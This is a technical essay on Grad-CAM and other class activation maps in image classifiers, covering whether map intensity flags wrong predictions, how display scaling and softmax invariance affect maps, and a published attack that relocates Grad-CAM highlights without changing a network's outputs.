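Some wrong predictions come with a high probability and a strong map. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, about 600 images per run had a probability of at least 90%, and about 15 of those predictions (2.5%) were wrong. The rate was much higher in the study of the Hanoi hospitals, where 56.6% of the findings that the DenseNet reported were false. Keeping only the half with the highest scores reduced this to 42.1%.

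Chapagai and colleagues explain that a map doesn't help here because a confident false positive comes from what the network scores as strong evidence for the finding, and such evidence produces a strong map. The map total is large because the logit is large, even if the patient's lungs are fine.

Shin and Kim give a more general argument. If a right and a wrong prediction have identical logits, any score that uses only the logits is the same for both images. The images may still differ in many ways before the linear layer. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 pooled channel values, and the highest probability compresses them into one number. For any given image, small changes in the pooled values affect this number along only one direction, and changes in the 2,047 directions at right angles to it have no effect, to a first approximation.

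The map total has the same limitation, and here it holds exactly. The total is a single weighted sum of the pooled values, so those values can change without affecting the total as long as their weighted sum stays the same.

The ignored directions may help to find errors. Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, removes the directions in which the pooled values of correctly classified images vary most. It then measures how far the remaining values are from those of training images that the network correctly assigned to the predicted class. A cat image misclassified as a dog may have logits typical of a dog but differ from dog images in other respects. Combining this distance with the highest probability raised the average AUROC on altered and unusual images from 0.8389 to 0.8401 for ResNet-50 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, another convolutional network. The gains are small, but they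 come from information that neither the logits nor the map totals contain. The detector still misses errors in which the image is typical of the wrong class in every respect.

An older approach splits the logit by channel. *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (2019) gives an example where a correct and an incorrect prediction of the same class had logits of 15.8 and 11.7, described as hard to tell apart. It also reports that the channels most specific to the predicted class often contribute less when the image is misclassified. A class activation map can't show this because it adds up the channels at each position. Two images may have the same map total even if one total comes mainly from channels that respond to a dog's face and the other from small contributions across many channels.

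### Measurements of the maps themselves

The evidence so far concerns logits, and we can apply it to map totals only through the identity that links the two. There are few direct measurements of map intensity on correct and incorrect predictions, and the existing ones are small, ambiguous or about something slightly different.

*Deep learning‐based 3D classification of head and neck cancer PET/MRI* recorded the highest Grad-CAM value in each slice of a patient's scan and compared it with whether the slice contained cancer. This measures the map's intensity, but it follows one class across slices and doesn't compare correct predictions with wrong ones. The analysis covered the 12 patients whom the network classified as positive, only two of whom were false positives.

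*Deep learning in veterinary medicine* comes closer, describing averaged Grad-CAM maps for "abnormal" on 45 chest radiographs of cats. The maps had warm colours on true positives and cool colours on false positives, as the tendency would suggest. They were also warm on false negatives, where the network had missed an abnormality. Because "abnormal" was the true label for these images but not the predicted class, the warm areas show evidence that was present but not sufficient. Similarly, Chapagai and colleagues found that their DenseNet's maps of missed findings were more concentrated on the chest than its maps of findings that were truly absent. However, the cat study reports only colours, not numbers, and colours are comparable between images only if all the maps share one scale.

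*BrainFusionNet* (Ahad et al., 2026) reports a mean "pixel intensity" of 61 for correctly classified brain scans and 45 for misclassified ones, but it is unclear whether these values describe the Grad-CAM maps or the brightness of the scans. A second breakdown gives means of 53 for true positives, 48 for true negatives, 50 for false positives and 62 for false negatives. If the correctly classified scans are the true positives and true negatives, their mean must lie between 48 and 53, and the mean for the errors must lie between 50 and 62, so the two breakdowns must use different images or different definitions. The first gives a higher mean for correct classifications, while the second suggests a higher mean for errors, so it seems best not to rely on either.

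Other studies describe the shape of the maps. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) reports that the maps of four misclassified retinal scans looked less focal than those of correctly classified ones, but notes that this is only a visual impression. The model gave one of the four wrong predictions a probability of 93.8%. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026) reports that some maps of misclassified leaves were diffuse and low in contrast, while others concentrated on a spot that resembled the symptoms of another disease. The software rescaled each map to the range 0 to 1, so the raw intensities are unknown.

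The largest of these studies, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026), found a small difference in the opposite direction. It tested a method that returns several labels when the network is uncertain. On 1,000 images of organs, the maps for uncertain predictions were slightly more concentrated than those for certain ones, with a mean entropy of 15.16 against 15.37 (lower is more concentrated). A spread-out map therefore isn't a reliable sign that the network is uncertain. It can also be as strong in total as a concentrated map, since a value of 2 at each of four positions adds up to the same as a single peak of 8.

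### Gradients taken after softmax

All of this assumes the software computes the map from the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM that way, but Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found implementations that take the gradient of the softmax probability instead. Using the probability can reverse the order of the maps.

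Write P_c for the probability of class c and S_i for the logit of class i. Lerma and Lucas derive

∂P_c / ∂S_i = P_c (δ_ic − P_i)

where δ_ic is 1 if i and c are the same class and 0 otherwise. In the two-class network, let p be the probability of "dog". Raising the dog logit slightly changes p at the rate p(1 − p), and raising the cat logit changes it at the rate −p(1 − p). Each channel feeds into both logits, so its weight in the Grad-CAM map for "dog" becomes

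p(1 − p) (w_k^dog − w_k^cat)

The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.0025 for image A, where the network is almost certain, and about 0.197 for images B and C. It reduces the weight of channel 1 from 2 to about 0.005 on image A, but only to about 0.39 on image B. Before the software removes negative values, the map's values sum to p(1 − p) times the lead of "dog".

| Image | Prediction | Map total from the logit | Map total from the probability | The same without negative values |
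|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 8 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| B | Wrong | 3 | 0.197 | 0.59 |
| C | Wrong | 10 | 0.197 | 1.97 |

The correctly classified dog now has by far the faintest map, even though the evidence in image A is as strong as before. This happens because a gradient measures how much a small change in the evidence would change the probability. Once the probability is near 100%, slightly more evidence for "dog" can hardly raise it.

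A faint map of this kind isn't a reliable sign of certainty either. With two classes, the total before negative values are removed is zero when the classes are tied. It rises to about 0.22 when the predicted class has a probability of about 82%, then falls towards zero again. A very low total can therefore mean the network was either nearly undecided or nearly certain.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour gradients taken after softmax, because training minimises a loss that depends on the probabilities. On a correctly classified image, the gradient of the predicted class's probability captures the whole effect of a feature on the loss, while the gradient of its logit does not. But they suggest that the logit may work better for methods whose gradients tend to vanish when the model is nearly certain, including Grad-CAM. The example gives a further reason to prefer the logit when comparing intensity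 between images.

They also tried the logarithm of the probability. In the two-class case this replaces p(1 − p) with 1 − p, so the totals for images A and B become about 0.015 and 0.27, and the order stays reversed. For a picture they ran through the network VGG19, the Grad-CAM maps from the probability and from its logarithm looked almost the same.

The heatmap alone doesn't show which score the software used, so anyone comparing intensities needs to check the code, including whether the network's last layer already applies softmax.

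### Does intensity add anything?

For a network with pooling and one linear layer, the sum of the raw map's values can be calculated from the logit, so it gives no further information.

The logit doesn't determine the map's peak or the sum of its positive values, so in principle these could contain further information about errors. None of the studies above tests whether they do. To help find doubtful predictions, they would have to improve on the highest probability, which the network computes anyway and which beat the highest logit on all seven sets of images in the table. It makes sense to check that probability first, or the predicted class's lead over the runner-up.

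The map does add information about location. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether this information helps to detect errors in 303,768 decisions by each of two networks. For each decision, they divided the share of the map that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. This ratio measures location independently of intensity, because multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change it. They fitted two error detectors on data from the training hospital. One used the score's distance above or below the threshold and its stability when the image was mirrored, and the other also used the chest ratio.

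Adding the ratio did not meaningfully improve detection at the training hospital, in California or in Hanoi. For reported findings, the confidence intervals rule out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011. For the DenseNet in Hanoi, AUROC fell by 0.023. At the training hospital, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after adjusting for the other two signals, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer, so the detector gave the ratio the wrong sign there. Refitting the detector with local labels helped find some missed abnormalities but did not improve the detection of false reports. When the researchers kept the half of the Hanoi reports with the highest chest ratio, 50.3% were false, compared with 42.1% when they selected by the score alone.

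## How scaling for display hides intensity

Readers almost always see a class activation map as a coloured overlay on a photograph. The software that produces the overlay changes the map's values in several steps, and these usually remove any difference in strength between the maps for a right and a wrong prediction.

### From raw map to coloured overlay

The Keras example by fchollet sets negative values to zero, divides the map by its largest value, colours the small grid, enlarges it to the size of the photograph and adds it to the photograph at 40% strength. The satellite-image toolbox aitlas, whose code builds on pytorch-grad-cam, also subtracts the map's smallest value before dividing (min-max scaling), and it enlarges the map before colouring it. MONAI enlarges the map first and then applies min-max scaling.

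Removing negative values discards the evidence against the class. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes this step as a heuristic that Grad-CAM introduced and later methods adopted. The paper defends applying it to the finished sum, where a positive value means the position raised the score.

Dividing by the maximum discards the scale, so doubling every value in the map would not change the displayed map. Min-max scaling can also move the zero point, as in the dog map of the cat with folded ears from the first numerical example.

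| Position | Raw value | Negatives removed, divided by maximum | Min-max, negatives kept | Min-max, if the top right were −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Bottom right | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.44 |

If negative values were kept, a position with no evidence would get a value of 0.2, or 0.5 in the last column. One very low value therefore brightens the rest of the map. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found that this is not rare in real datasets. On the affected images, almost the whole picture counted as the object.

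MONAI's plain CAM works like the last two columns because, unlike its Grad-CAM, it doesn't remove negative values. It also adds the last layer's bias to every position, but this doesn't change the picture because subtracting the minimum cancels any added constant.

Enlarging a 7-by-7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels produces 1,024 times as many values, most of which the software interpolates. Adding them up no longer gives the logit unless one corrects for the number of pixels. Colouring the grid before enlarging it, as in the Keras example, also has a small effect, because the software can then blend colours instead of numbers. A blend of the blue and red ends of the scale is purple, which doesn't stand for any value.

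Both the Keras example and aitlas use jet, a rainbow scale from dark blue to dark red. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that rainbow scales are controversial but uses one because it is still the norm for such maps. Jet's middle colours, cyan and yellow, are lighter than either end, so a smooth change in value can look like an edge. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead uses cividis, whose colours change evenly and remain legible to colour-blind readers. However, it still applies min-max scaling to each map, which loses the original scale, and changing the colours cannot restore it. *Visualizing Results*, in the documentation for the Python heatmap library Zennit, describes a blue-white-red scale that can show negative values if the earlier steps have kept them.

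Finally, aitlas blends the colours equally with the photograph and divides the result by its maximum, so the brightness of the final picture depends partly on the photograph.

### Images A and B on the same page

The small network correctly predicted "dog" for image A and mistook a cat for a dog on weak evidence in image B. Image C is the cat with strong evidence for both animals. The table lists the values in each image's dog map from top left to bottom right, before and after scaling. Both kinds of scaling give the same result here because the smallest value in each map is zero.

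| Image | Prediction | Raw values | Raw total | Displayed values | Displayed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 8 | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 | 1.33 |
| B | Wrong | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| C | Wrong | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

All three maps now peak at 1. B's map looks exactly like C's, although C's raw values are more than three times as large, so a reader can no longer see that the evidence behind the error on B was weak.

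A's map still looks slightly stronger, but only because its evidence covers two positions. The displayed total is the sum of the positive values divided by the peak, so it measures how widely the evidence is spread. A map with the value 1 at three positions has the same raw total as B's, but its displayed total is 3, so it would look much stronger than A's. A map with the value 2 at all four positions appears solid red if the software divides by the maximum, but solid blue if the software uses min-max scaling, as in aitlas, because subtracting the minimum leaves only zeros.

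The Keras example prints a logit of 9.86 for an African elephant in one photograph and 4.61 for the chow in another. After scaling, both maps peak at 1, so the pictures don't show this difference.

Scaling can also hide differences in intensity within a single image. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026) divides brain scans into overlapping blocks to outline tumours, applies min-max scaling to the Grad-CAM map of each block and reassembles the blocks into one volume. A block with hardly any evidence of tumour can therefore have as high a peak as a block full of tumour. The study also defines a mean heatmap intensity. If this mean is calculated from the rescaled blocks, it mostly measures how spread out the activation is.

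Rescaling can even change which method ranks first in a comparison. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) examined how evaluation software scores predicted outlines of objects. One test prediction had the right shape but low confidence, and it ranked last under a fixed threshold of 0.5. Min-max scaling raised its values above the threshold and moved it to first place.

### Blank maps

If every value in a map is negative, setting negative values to zero leaves nothing to show. In *CAPE*, Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues compare older methods with their own, which divides a class's probability among regions of the image. One comparison used a ResNet-50 that distinguishes patients with chronic myelomonocytic leukaemia (CMML), a blood cancer, from people without it by their monocytes, a type of white blood cell. For one cell from a patient with CMML, the network gave "CMML" a probability of 100.0%,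 but CAM, Grad-CAM and Lift-CAM (another variant) highlighted nothing, because all the values were negative and the software had set them to zero.

The network can assign a high probability to a class even when the map for that class is blank, because softmax uses only the differences between logits. If the logit is −2 for "CMML" and −9 for "normal", the probability of "CMML" is 99.9%, although both map totals are negative.

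A viewer could guess what the network had used in a photograph of a dog, but even specialists would struggle to do so with these cell images. Three haematologists rated 153 of them, and their answers matched the bone marrow diagnosis for 59.5%, 49.7% and 48.4% of the images.

Grad-CAM can also produce blank maps in another way. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) points out that a channel's averaged gradient can be negative even if the channel captures something the network relies on. The place where the channel responds most strongly then gets the most negative value, and if such channels dominate, the whole map is blank.

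Blank maps can also distort evaluations. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) found that some of its Grad-CAM maps contained only zeros and discarded those cases. This is understandable, since a blank map has no location to score, but the results then cover only the cases in which Grad-CAM produced a nonzero map.

Whether a reader sees a blank map depends on the software. Suppose a map has the values −1, −4, −3 and −2. The aitlas code shows it as a uniform dark blue. MONAI's plain CAM keeps negative values and rescales the map to 1, 0, 0.33 and 0.67 (ignoring its default setting, which also flips the scale). This looks like an ordinary heatmap, but its brightest point is only the place with the least evidence against the class. The Keras example shows the same map as blank, but its code divides zero by zero when a map's largest value is exactly zero.

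### A common scale for the whole dataset

In *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) try to recover what these steps remove. Their example is the cat from the previous section, whose dog map was stronger than that of a correctly classified dog. They attribute this to the missing scale. The software had rescaled each map separately, so the comparison doesn't show that the cat had the higher dog logit. The network distinguished cats from dogs with 99% accuracy, but pictures containing neither animal also received considerable dog maps.

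Their remedy is to keep the negative values and scale every map in the same way. They collect the weighted feature values over the training set, or over the validation set if time is short, and find the 10th and 90th percentiles, P10 and P90. Each value x in a map then becomes

tanh(αx + β)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is almost linear near zero and flattens towards 1 and −1. The constants α and β depend on the dataset but not on the image. The scaling is meant to map P10 to about 0.1 and P90 to about 0.9, and to compress values beyond them instead of cutting them off.

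If P10 is 0 and P90 is 6 in the running example, the peaks of the dog maps become 0.90 for image A, 0.66 for B and 0.98 for C. B's map is now visibly fainter than A's. The predictions for B and C are both wrong, yet C's map is the brightest of the three. The common scale restores the differences in intensity, but a wrong prediction can still have a bright map.

On the real pictures, the dog maps fell below the background level for cats and stayed close to it for pictures with neither animal. For a finch species in ImageNet, the rescaled Grad-CAM maps faded as the network's confidence fell, but the maps from the other methods did not.

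In the other half of their analysis, Li and colleagues rank the channels. For each channel and class, they add up the channel's weighted values over the image and average the result over the dataset. They then block all but the highest-ranking channels and measure the accuracy again. On cats and dogs, the top 5% of channels kept accuracy at 96.2%, compared with 98.5% for all channels, while the remaining 95% gave 50.7%, about chance. On ImageNet, it took the top 25% to come close to full accuracy (68.9% against 70.6%). On breast ultrasound, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 64.2% with only the top 5%. Blocking channels intervenes on the network itself, but it tests which channels matter over a whole dataset, not whether the map of one image highlights the right place.

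### Testing the common scale

To evaluate the scale, Li and colleagues summed the values of each map and correlated the totals with the logits for eight datasets and several methods. Pixel-wise Grad-CAM multiplies each feature value by its own gradient instead of the channel's average gradient. In the table, "own" means each map has its own scale, and "common" means all maps in a dataset share one.

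| Dataset and network | Grad-CAM, own | Grad-CAM, common | Pixel-wise, own | Pixel-wise, common | Grad-CAM++, own | Grad-CAM++, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet and VGG) | 0.892 | 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.651 |
| Cats and dogs (ResNet and VGG) | 0.754 | 0.995 | 0.686 | 0.999 | −0.422 | 0.820 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits (small transformer) | −0.678 | −0.811 | 0.545 | 0.999 | 0.019 | 0.029 |
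| MRI, rheumatoid arthritis (U-net encoder) | 0.704 | 0.763 | 0.457 | 0.999 | −0.331 | −0.271 |
| CT, malignant lung lesions (VGG11) | 0.553 | 0.980 | 0.758 | 0.999 | 0.071 | 0.485 |
| X-rays, pneumonia (ResNet34) | 0.849 | 0.983 | 0.827 | 0.999 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| Ultrasound, breast cancer (small convolutional network) | 0.532 | 1.000 | 0.532 | 1.000 | −0.340 | 0.825 |
| Skin photographs, melanoma (VGG11) | 0.946 | 0.999 | 0.945 | 0.999 | 0.266 | 0.790 |

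According to the abstract, all the correlations are very close to 100%. This is true of pixel-wise Grad-CAM and of XGrad-CAM, a variant not in the table, but not of Grad-CAM on MNIST and MRI or of Grad-CAM++ on any dataset. The abstract also gives an average increase of 15.5% for MNIST. This is a mean increase of 0.155 in the correlation across four methods, including Grad-CAM, whose correlation became more negative.

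The high correlations are unsurprising for some of these maps, because they follow from arithmetic. If average pooling and one linear layer follow the feature maps, the raw Grad-CAM map sums to the logit minus the bias. The pixel-wise map sums to the logit minus the contribution of the biases in a wider range of networks, those where only linear layers and ReLUs (steps that set negative values to zero) follow the feature maps. A correlation near 1 therefore shows that the scaling has preserved a relationship that already existed.

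A match between map totals and logits is not evidence that the maps highlight the right places. Randomly shuffling the positions within every map would leave all the totals and correlations unchanged. A map that spread the logit evenly over the whole image would also pass the test.

The test could still have failed, because tanh compresses high values and so the rescaled total can differ from the logit. In the running example, the total is about 1.61 for A and 1.28 for C, although C has the higher logit. The results suggest that this matters little on real grids, which have many more positions. The common-scale maps also keep their negative values, while the others don't, so the table can't separate the effect of the scale from that of the negative values.

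Li and colleagues attribute the negative correlation on MNIST to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over positions, which doesn't suit digits that mostly appear in the centre of the image. A common scale can't correct the faulty weights, but it made the mismatch with the logit clearer. The pixel-wise maps of the same network reached a correlation of 0.999.

Even when each map was scaled individually, the displayed totals on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.892 with the logit. These totals measure spread, but a large object can both spread the evidence and raise the logit, so a map that looks stronger may well go with a higher score. On ultrasound the correlation was only 0.532, and a reader can't tell from a single heatmap whether the correlation is strong or weak.

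### Other scales, and numbers beside the map

A simpler way to put maps on a common scale is to divide all the maps in a set by one number. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends the 99th percentile over the set rather than the maximum, which is sensitive to outliers. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) also uses the 99th percentile, but calculates it separately for each map to make maps more comparable across subjects. This makes the maps' locations easier to compare but removes the differences in strength between them.

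In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) measured how scaling each map separately affects images where nothing should light up. Their maps show where a network detects a concept, such as stripes, and, like CAMs, are weighted sums of feature maps. They added small artificial tags to images, so they knew where each tag was. They then compared min-max scaling of each map with scaling between fixed bounds estimated from example images with and without the concept.

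On images that contained the tag, both kinds of scaling located it about equally well. On 200 images without it, the maps' mean brightness (from 0 to 1) for the two tags the network had learned was 0.44 and 0.27 with separate scaling, but 0.003 and 0.001 with fixed bounds. This comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation with the logit, because any highlighting on an image without the tag is a false alarm.

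Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) build the strength into the map itself. In *CHiQPM*, they observe that heatmaps generally don't convey certainty, and they show a separate map for each feature, dimmed if the feature is weaker than usual. A feature at 30% of its typical activation gets 30% of the full brightness, and anything above the typical level gets 100%. The typical level is the mean over training images in which the feature is active, so the method works on a single new image. The method suits their network because its features are almost always either clearly active or clearly inactive. Channels that vary more gradually would lack such a natural reference point.

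*Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) multiplies the channel weights by the network's confidence and averages the results over several randomised runs, so confident runs count for more. But if the software later divides the finished map by its own maximum, any factor common to all the runs cancels out, and the map for an uncertain prediction can look as bright as the map for a confident one.

Scaling each map separately is reasonable when the maps come from methods with different units. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares explanation methods on 1,000 images, applies min-max scaling to every map so that its measures assess location rather than arbitrary differences in scale. When one method maps two images, however, the difference in scale is not arbitrary.

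A shared scale also has a drawback, which is that it hides weaker structure. *Raising the Ceiling* (2026) describes this problem in heatmaps of where people look in a picture, and notes that scaling each heatmap separately makes a nearly even distribution look as "hot" as a sharply peaked one. It combines shared colours with contour lines at logarithmic intervals, which keep faint detail visible. The same method could work for class activation maps, although their negative values would need separate treatment because they have no logarithm.

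The easiest fix is to print the numbers with the map. Chowdhury and colleagues put the class probability under each map, which shows that the network gave "frigatebird" 99.3% on one photograph and "Anna hummingbird" only 54.7% on another. A colour bar in the map's original units would also show the peak value. Printing the second-ranked class's probability would help too, since it would reveal a close decision like the one on image C.

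## What softmax leaves undetermined in the map

Printing a map's peak value, or putting all maps on one scale, helps only to the extent that the raw values are meaningful. Softmax leaves those values partly undetermined because it uses only the differences between logits. Two networks can therefore give every image the same probabilities and still produce different maps.

### Adding the same number for every class

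Take one channel k and add a number δ to the weight that connects it to each class. With sum pooling, every logit rises by δF_k, where F_k is the channel's pooled value. The probabilities stay the same because the extra factor e^(δF_k) cancels:

e^(S_c + δF_k) / Σ_j e^(S_j + δF_k) = e^(S_c) / Σ_j e^(S_j)

But the map for class c becomes M_c(x, y) + δ f_k(x, y), so every class's map gets brighter wherever channel k is active, or dimmer if δ is negative.

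The table shows two such shifts applied to the small network and image B, the cat that the network misclassifies as a dog. Weights are listed for channel 1 and then channel 2, and map values are listed from top left to bottom right.

| | Original weights | 3 added for channel 2 | 2 subtracted for channel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog weights | 2, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cat weights | 0, 2 | 0, 5 | −2, 2 |
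| Dog logit | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cat logit | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Dog map | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Cat map | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 5 | −3, 0, 0, 2 |

After the first shift, the dog map highlights the bottom right as strongly as the top left. Yet each unit of channel 2 still raises the cat logit by 2 more than it raises the dog logit, so the bottom right is the place that favours "cat".

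The second shift makes both dog weights zero, so the dog map is blank on every image, including image A, which the network still classifies as a dog with a probability of 99.8%. It also removes the difference in strength between the dog maps of A and B, which was originally 8 against 3. Whether maps are weaker on misclassified images therefore depends partly on the shift, which has no effect on the predictions.

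In a ResNet-50, we can pick a number for each of the 2,048 channels and add it to that channel's weight for every class without changing any probability. With the right numbers, we can turn the map for one class into any weighted sum of the channels. But we can't highlight a place where all the channels are zero, or change the difference between the raw maps for two classes.

*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) calls the brightening an additive logit shift. It calls it sign collapse when subtraction turns positive weights negative and a highlighted region vanishes. The two are the same operation with opposite signs of δ.

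Kim and colleagues had already raised a simpler version of the objection, which adds the same constant to every class's score at every position. Min-max scaling cancels that constant but not a channel shift, because a channel's values vary by position. After min-max scaling, image B's dog map is 1, 0, 0, 0 with the original weights and 1, 0, 0, 1 with the first shift.

The map total still equals the logit after these shifts. After the first shift, the dog map adds up to 6, which is the new logit, but 3 of those units were also added to "cat". The map therefore accounts for the whole logit, but it can include evidence that made no difference to whether the network predicted "dog" or "cat".

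### The same problem for gradients

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make the argument for any classifier that ends in softmax. Suppose g is any function that maps an image x to a single number. Adding g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient. Since g is arbitrary, a logit's gradient can be arbitrary too. The channel shift is the special case where g(x) is δF_k. They conclude that a logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. They work with gradients with respect to pixels, but the derivation also holds for gradients with respect to the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses.

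Even so, logit gradients in ordinary networks often highlight something sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. One can read e raised to the dog logit as an unscaled probability of this image and the label "dog" occurring together. The logit's gradient then shows which changes would make the picture more typical of a dog. The gradient will look reasonable if the implicit model resembles real dogs, but the loss doesn't require it to.

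They tested this idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with four versions of an 18-layer ResNet. One was an ordinary network, and the other three each had an extra training term. One term pulled the implicit model towards the real images, another pushed it away from them, and the third penalized large gradients. They then erased the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important. Accuracy fell least for the network whose implicit model was pulled towards the images and the one with the gradient penalty, and most for the one whose implicit model was pushed away.

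A second test used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to erase for the ordinary one. Gradients from two of the other networks did better than its own. This fits the suggestion that gradients partly describe the data, and would be odd if a gradient mainly described the decisions of the network it came from. The improvement came with lower accuracy, which fell from 78.0% to 72.2% with the pull towards the data and to 76.6% with the gradient penalty.

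Srinivas and Fleuret advise avoiding logit gradients, or at least using them only with networks trained in one of these two ways. They also recommend that deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy, since a change in the logit has the same ambiguity as the logit.

### A misleading map with identical outputs

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a network that uses this freedom. They took a VGG19 trained on ImageNet, summed the activations of all channels in the top-left cell of its last pooling layer, and added 10 times that sum to every logit. The altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original for any image.

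The altered network's Grad-CAM maps are very different from the original's. In one picture, the original network's map for "soccer ball" covered the ball, while the altered network's map covered the upper left corner. The map for "maze" in the same picture moved from the lines on the grass to that corner, and a map for a dog in another picture also moved to the upper left corner. Maps computed from the probabilities didn't change, because the added term cancels before the gradient reaches the feature maps.

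It is a little puzzling that the highlight appears in the corner. Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, so the new connection should raise every channel's weight by the same amount and brighten every place with strong activations, not just the corner. Pixel-wise Grad-CAM doesn't average, so it would pick out the corner. Lerma and Lucas don't discuss this, but it doesn't affect their main point, because with either method the map changes while the outputs stay the same.

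The attack needs no training and no altered images. Someone could upload such a network to a public repository, and a user who compared its predictions with the original's would find no difference. Lerma and Lucas contrast this with a network that recognises horses by a watermark in the photographs. A map that highlights the watermark correctly exposes a fault in that network, whereas the highlighted corner here reveals nothing about how the attacked network tells a ball from a dog.

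### What training does to the shift

The argument so far shows that misleading networks exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. There is good reason to think that plain gradient descent mostly doesn't produce them.

The training step given earlier, Δw_k^c = η (t_c − P_c) F_k, applies to the usual loss, called cross-entropy. The label values t_c and the probabilities P_c both add up to 1 over all classes, so the changes to one channel's weights cancel:

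Σ_c Δw_k^c = η F_k (Σ_c t_c − Σ_c P_c) = η F_k (1 − 1) = 0

So a training step subtracts from some classes' weights for a channel exactly what it adds to the others'. In the earlier step on image B, channel 1's weights went from 2 and 0 to about 1.89 and 0.11, and their sum remained 2. The sum also stays the same when training on a batch of images, because the batch's step is an average of such steps. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that this is also true with momentum, which combines past steps.

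Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues derive this result from a symmetry of softmax in *Neural Mechanics* (2020). Adding the same amount to every weight for one channel doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. They compare the constant sum of these weights to the conserved quantities of physics, which also follow from symmetries.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step. It therefore shrinks the sum as well. After n steps,

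Σ_c w_k^c(n) = (1 − ηλ)^n Σ_c w_k^c(0) ≈ e^(−ηλn) Σ_c w_k^c(0)

With a step size of 0.1, the sum halves about every 69,000 steps when λ is 0.0001 and about every 1,400 steps when λ is 0.005. Kunin and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet and tracked these sums in its last layer. The measurements matched the predicted curves almost perfectly, including the oscillations predicted for very high momentum.

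The shift also depends on its starting value, which is usually small. If the initial weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, their average over 1,000 classes is typically about 3% of the size of a single weight. A large ImageNet classifier trained by plain gradient descent should therefore have hardly any shift in its last layer. With two classes, the average is about 71%, so a two-class network can have a larger accidental shift, at least until weight decay removes it.

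The reply fails for Adam, a widely used optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose plain gradient descent would change one channel's weights for three classes in the proportions 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, which add to zero. Adam's first step makes all three changes the same size (η, −η and −η), so the sum of the weights falls by η. With two classes, the gradients are always equal and opposite, so Adam preserves the sum.

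Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the drift in language models, whose last layer has one weight vector for each word piece instead of each class. They divided the length of the average weight vector by the average length of the vectors. In models with 125 to 760 million parameters, this ratio was between 63% and 82% after training with Adam, and between 1% and 3% with a version of Adam modified to use the same divisor for every word piece.

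These figures show that the drift can be large, but it is probably smaller in image classifiers. Some word pieces are thousands of times more common than others, which makes Adam's divisors very uneven, whereas ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size. A medical dataset with several rare diagnoses might fall in between.

Further training also can't repair the network that Lerma and Lucas altered. The loss doesn't depend on the term they added, so training has no gradient that would remove it. Weight decay would shrink the factor of 10 only if that factor were a trainable weight.

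### Centred weights

One natural way to remove this ambiguity is to subtract from each weight its channel's average weight over all classes. The centred weights are the same whichever shift the network started with. In the example, all three columns of the table give centred weights of 1 and −1 for "dog" and −1 and 1 for "cat".

Image B's centred dog map is 1.5, 0, 0, −1. The bottom-right position now counts against "dog", as it should. The values sum to 0.5, which is how far the dog logit is above the average of the two logits. The centred cat map has the same values with opposite signs. Centring leaves the dog logit's lead at 1 and the probability of "dog" at 0.731.

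Weight decay gives a reason to prefer this convention to an arbitrary one. It favours the centred weights because they have the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that give the same probabilities. For Grad-CAM, the equivalent is to subtract the average of all the logits before taking the gradient. This cancels anything added equally to every logit, whether or not it comes from the last layer's weights, so it would undo the attack on VGG19.

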